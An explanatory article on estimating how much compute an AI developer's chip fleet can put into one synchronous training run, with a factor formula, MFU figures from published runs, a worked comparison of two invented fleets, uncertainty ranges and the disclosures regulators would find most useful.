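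Large models need several linked chips just to generate text. Each copy of TensorHub's trillion-parameter model took 16 GPUs, each holding 66 GB of weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 GB of memory each. These chips have to exchange data for every token, so a thousand GPUs, each in a different place, couldn't run the model at a useful speed.

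### How much compute each stage takes

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so estimates are rough. The best-known is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. CIO's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) reports that about 10% of $5 billion in R&D spending went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to scaling, synthetic data and basic research.

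Stock market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since allowed similar estimates. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares each company's spending over a year with the compute used for models it released about one quarter later. According to the analysis, three companies are too few to show how the share varies between developers. The OpenAI estimate is also becoming dated, as the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

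RL's share of training compute has clearly grown, but it is uncertain by how much. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from RL and other work after pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that RL for Composer 1.5, an earlier Cursor model, used more compute than pretraining its base model. Neither source gives a share that applies to frontier developers in general.

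Even if final runs take only 10% of a developer's yearly compute, the other 90% isn't all suitable for scattered chips. Some experiments have to be large to test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a big one. Final runs are also unevenly spread over the year. If a developer uses that 10% within three months, it needs 40% of its average fleet for the year during those months, and those chips have to be linked for a synchronous pretraining run.

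## A worked estimate of usable training capacity

On paper, a fleet can do as much arithmetic as its number of chips times their peak speed times the length of the run. Five factors reduce that to usable capacity, the amount that one training run can really get:

usable FLOP = chips × peak speed × share assigned × share linked × efficiency after mixing × MFU × goodput × time.

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence that sets it |
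| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips × peak speed | Speed on paper, in the number format the run will use | Sales, customs, satellite or power data |
| Share assigned | Part of the fleet that the owner gives to this run | Rental contracts, spending accounts, spares held back |
| Share linked | Part of the assigned chips that can work on the same model | Chips at each site, bandwidth between sites, largest past job |
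| Efficiency after mixing | Speed of the mixed run, divided by the sum of its groups' speeds when each trains alone | A short timed run |
| MFU | Share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic | Tokens per second on a similar model |
| Goodput | Share of chip time spent on steps that count | Logs of interruptions and recoveries |
| Time | Length of the run in seconds | The developer's schedule |

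The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a shorter formula for developers who have to work out how much compute a model took. The formula multiplies the number of chips, the duration, the peak speed and the average utilisation. It can leave out the two shares because it counts only the chips in the run. For mixed chips, it uses a weighted average of their peak speeds, so the utilisation figure has to include any loss from mixing.

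For Reflection's Beam run, the longer formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP using the average MFU of 18%, about 8% more than the model's size and training data imply. With the steady MFU of 21%, the estimate would be 27% too high.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest for spares and less urgent work. The 6,144 GPUs therefore took up 96 racks, which held 6,912 GPUs in total. An estimate based on installed chips would have to set the share assigned to the job at 0.89 at most, even for a cluster built only for that job.

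### Recent MFU values

Developers seldom publish their MFU. In one analysis of training compute, Epoch AI had hardware utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

One of the highest recent values comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a safety study that trained small models on H100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives two values for a single training run of an 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and video. Nvidia's engineers measured DeepSeek-V3 in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. The figure for xAI comes from an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*.

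| Run | Chips | MFU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100s | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 test, long sequences | 256 H100s | about 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 test, 8-bit | 1,024 H100s | 37% of the 16-bit peak, 19% of the 8-bit peak |
| Image and video model | 256 GB200s | 26%, or 33% counting repeated arithmetic |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 18% on average |
| Beam, later training on 512,000-token texts | GB300s | 7.7% |
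| xAI | about 500,000 GPUs | about 11% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in which calculations are counted. Training the image and video model involved recomputing activations to save memory, and counting that repeated work raises the figure from 26% to 33%. The formula should use 26%, because repeating a calculation doesn't train the model any further. Reflection's 7.7% leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention was only about 2% of the total arithmetic in Beam's pretraining, but its share is much larger on very long texts, so the chips' actual utilization was probably higher than 7.7%.

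The peak speed and the MFU must also use the same number format. Nvidia's 8-bit test ran at 368 TFLOP/s per H100, and multiplying the 37% by the 8-bit peak would give twice that speed. The mismatch is larger in 4-bit training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists Nvidia's B300 at 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit and 13,500 in 4-bit. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that the MFU of a 4-bit run can exceed 100% when measured against the 16-bit peak.

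The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gives 20 to 60% as the usual range for language models. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese developers, and less for reinforcement learning. A researcher at one of xAI's rivals told The Information that most competitors find it hard to get above 40%. A result of 40% is therefore good for a very large run.

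### Two fleets of a million H100-equivalents

The two fleets in this example are invented, and all their values are illustrative. Fleet A has one type of chip on one campus, and Fleet B has three types of chip at twelve sites. Each has a million H100-equivalents, which is a realistic size. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory used about that many at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. At 989 TFLOP/s for each H100-equivalent, either fleet could do 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at peak speed.

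| Factor | Fleet A | Fleet B | A ÷ B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share assigned | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| Share linked | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Efficiency after mixing | 1 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| MFU | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| Goodput | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| All five multiplied | 0.17 | 0.027 | 6.3 |
| Usable FLOP in 100 days | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 |

(The 989 TFLOP/s is a 16-bit speed, so for chips that don't run twice as fast in 8-bit, it is safer to start from the actual chips.)

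Most of the sixfold gap comes from the number of chips in the run. Fleet A's run gets 500,000 H100-equivalents. Fleet B's owner assigns 300,000, but only 120,000 of them can work on the same model. This difference alone makes a 4.2-fold gap, and mixing, MFU and goodput together multiply it by only 1.5. If Fleet B matched Fleet A on all three, it would still have less than a quarter of Fleet A's capacity.

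The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In 100 days, Fleet A could do nearly three times as much computation, and Fleet B a little under half as much. Both totals are far above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A regulator concerned with that threshold would have reason to watch either fleet.

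Low-communication training could let many of Fleet B's other sites join the run. If it raised the linked share to 0.9, usable capacity would rise to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the gap would fall to about 2.8. However, the method is less efficient, and Epoch AI's trend from small DiLoCo models implies that twelve sites need about 1.6 times as much computation as one for the same result. On that estimate, Fleet B's run would be equivalent to about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP of ordinary training, and the gap would be about 4.5. Sites left out of the run could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

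The shares assigned to both fleets are high. Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, according to Epoch AI. R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's spending figures, about 60% of Anthropic's. If half of a fleet's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to one final run a year, a 100-day run would get about 18% of the fleet while it lasted. Fleet A would then deliver about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. To give a run a share of 0.5, an owner would have to put a lot of other work aside.

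### Counting the same loss twice

Stragglers are the easiest loss to count twice, because an MFU measured over a real run already includes them. Deducting another 10% would wrongly cut Fleet A's result from 1.5 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *ML Goodput measurement*, from the documentation for Google's MaxText training library, likewise treats variation in step time as a separate measure from goodput. A deduction for stragglers is right only when the MFU comes from a short test on healthy machines, as in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks. Those benchmarks also spread tokens evenly among the experts, which doesn't happen perfectly in real runs.

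The factor for efficiency after mixing can cause the same error. If someone measured the MFU on the mixed run itself, the MFU already includes the loss from mixing, so that factor should be 1.

xAI's 11% may include even more. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to the quiet periods when researchers study their results and decide what to try next. If the memo averaged over those periods, the 11% already covers chips that no run was using, and multiplying it by a share assigned would count their idle time again.

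### Factors that affect each other

The factors in the formula are rarely independent, though it multiplies them as if they were. For example, Fleet B's linked share depends on which chips the owner assigns. With twelve equal sites, the owner could assign 300,000 H100-equivalents by using 25,000 at every site, or by using all the chips at three sites and most of a fourth. If those four sites had good links to one another, the linked share could be close to 1, and usable capacity would be about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than Fleet B would get from low-communication training, and it requires no change to the training method, but the owner would have to move everyone else's work off those sites.

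Placement matters within a site too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that congestion from assigning machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower. An owner who raises the share of chips assigned by using whichever ones are free may lose more in MFU than the extra chips add.

Linking more chips also lowers goodput because more parts can fail. If Fleet A's run used 200,000 GB200s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, and they failed as rarely as those in Meta's Prometheus cluster do now, the run would stop about every 16 minutes. With one-second saves, it would have to restart in under two minutes to keep a goodput of 0.85. With 500,000 H100s instead, it would stop about every six and a half minutes and have to restart in about 30 seconds. Full restarts have taken Meta up to 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Fleet A's goodput therefore assumes elastic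 training or something like it. It also depends on the number of physical chips, which can't be worked out from a total in H100-equivalents.

### Borrowing another owner's figures

Fleet A would deliver 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP at the MFU in *Deep Ignorance*, 6.5 × 10^26 at Beam's and 4.0 × 10^26 at xAI's. The choice of MFU can therefore change the result fivefold, nearly as much as the whole difference between the two fleets.

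Size and model design explain part of this. A small model without experts needs little communication, so its MFU is a poor guide to that of a mixture-of-experts run on thousands of chips. Chips also differ in how much of their advertised peak they can reach. *LLMQ* (2025) found that, in a plain matrix multiplication, Nvidia's L40S reached only three-quarters of its advertised peak, while the RTX 5060 Ti reached 108%. An MFU of 40% would be much harder to achieve on the L40S than on the RTX 5060 Ti, so an estimate for a mixed fleet needs a separate MFU for each type of chip.

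If the owner has no figure, the best substitute is one from a run with a similar model, chip, number format and size. If no such run exists, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a precise number from a different kind of run.

### Stating a range

Suppose an analyst isn't sure of Fleet B's values and gives each a low and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that the true value is outside that range. The "spread" in the table is the high estimate divided by the central one.

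| Factor | Low | Central | High | Spread | Overall spread if this factor were known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share assigned | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Share linked | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Efficiency after mixing | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| MFU | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Goodput | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 2.4 |

Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives 4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. That range is too wide unless the factors all rise and fall together. If they are independent, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and

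overall spread = exp(√(sum of (ln spread)²)),

which comes to 2.4. The range is then 9 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^26.

Assuming independence probably makes the range too narrow, because an owner determined to train one very large model would assign more chips and link more of them. If those two shares move together and the rest stay independent, the overall spread is 3.2. On this estimate, Fleet B could put about 2 × 10^26 FLOP into one synchronous run in 100 days, with a 90% range of 7 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26.

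An estimate for a real fleet also needs a range for the number of chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for Meta's laboratory is 606,000 to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, a spread of about 1.6. Including this range in the independent calculation would raise the overall spread from 2.4 to 2.8.

A comparison of two fleets can be more certain than the estimate of either fleet's total capacity. When Epoch AI simulates uncertainty in training costs, it applies each sampled MFU to every model because it expects industry conditions to affect them all. If shared conditions also affect the two fleets here, overestimating MFU for both hardly changes how they compare.

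### The most useful disclosures

The last column of the table shows how much it would help to know each factor exactly. Knowing Fleet B's linked share would cut the overall spread from 2.4 to 1.7, while knowing its goodput would barely change it. The most useful disclosures, in rough order, are:

1. **How the chips are linked.** This means the number of chips at each site, the bandwidth between sites, and the largest job the owner has run across them. SemiAnalysis, for example, described xAI's Colossus 1 as a single cluster of roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, which says far more about its largest possible run than xAI's total would.
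2. **Who has the use of them.** A list of rented and reserved chips, with dates, would settle most of the share assigned. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports, so a total under its name could be very misleading.
3. **The basic facts of one completed run.** The model's active parameters, its training tokens, the chips used and the dates are enough to calculate MFU, goodput and mixing efficiency as a single number.
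4. **How the owner measures MFU.** The figure needs its number format, peak speed and time period, and a note on whether it includes repeated arithmetic.

Knowing both shares exactly would reduce Fleet B's overall spread to 1.5, while knowing the other three factors exactly would reduce it only to 2.2. Companies publish MFU and goodput more often than they publish what their networks can link, so outsiders tend to have the data that narrows the estimate less.

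Outsiders can check some of these figures. The Joint Research Centre compared 23 pairs of estimates. In each pair, one estimate was based on hardware and the other on model size and data, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Centre recommends that developers report both, since a large difference can reveal an error. Power records could also serve as a check, because a chip generally draws more power the harder it works. But according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), this relationship should be simple only when arithmetic limits the speed, not when the chips are waiting for data from memory.

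European rules already require some of this. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the compute that went into a particular model to within 30%, and asks them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates don't cover how much of the owner's fleet could be used in the next run.
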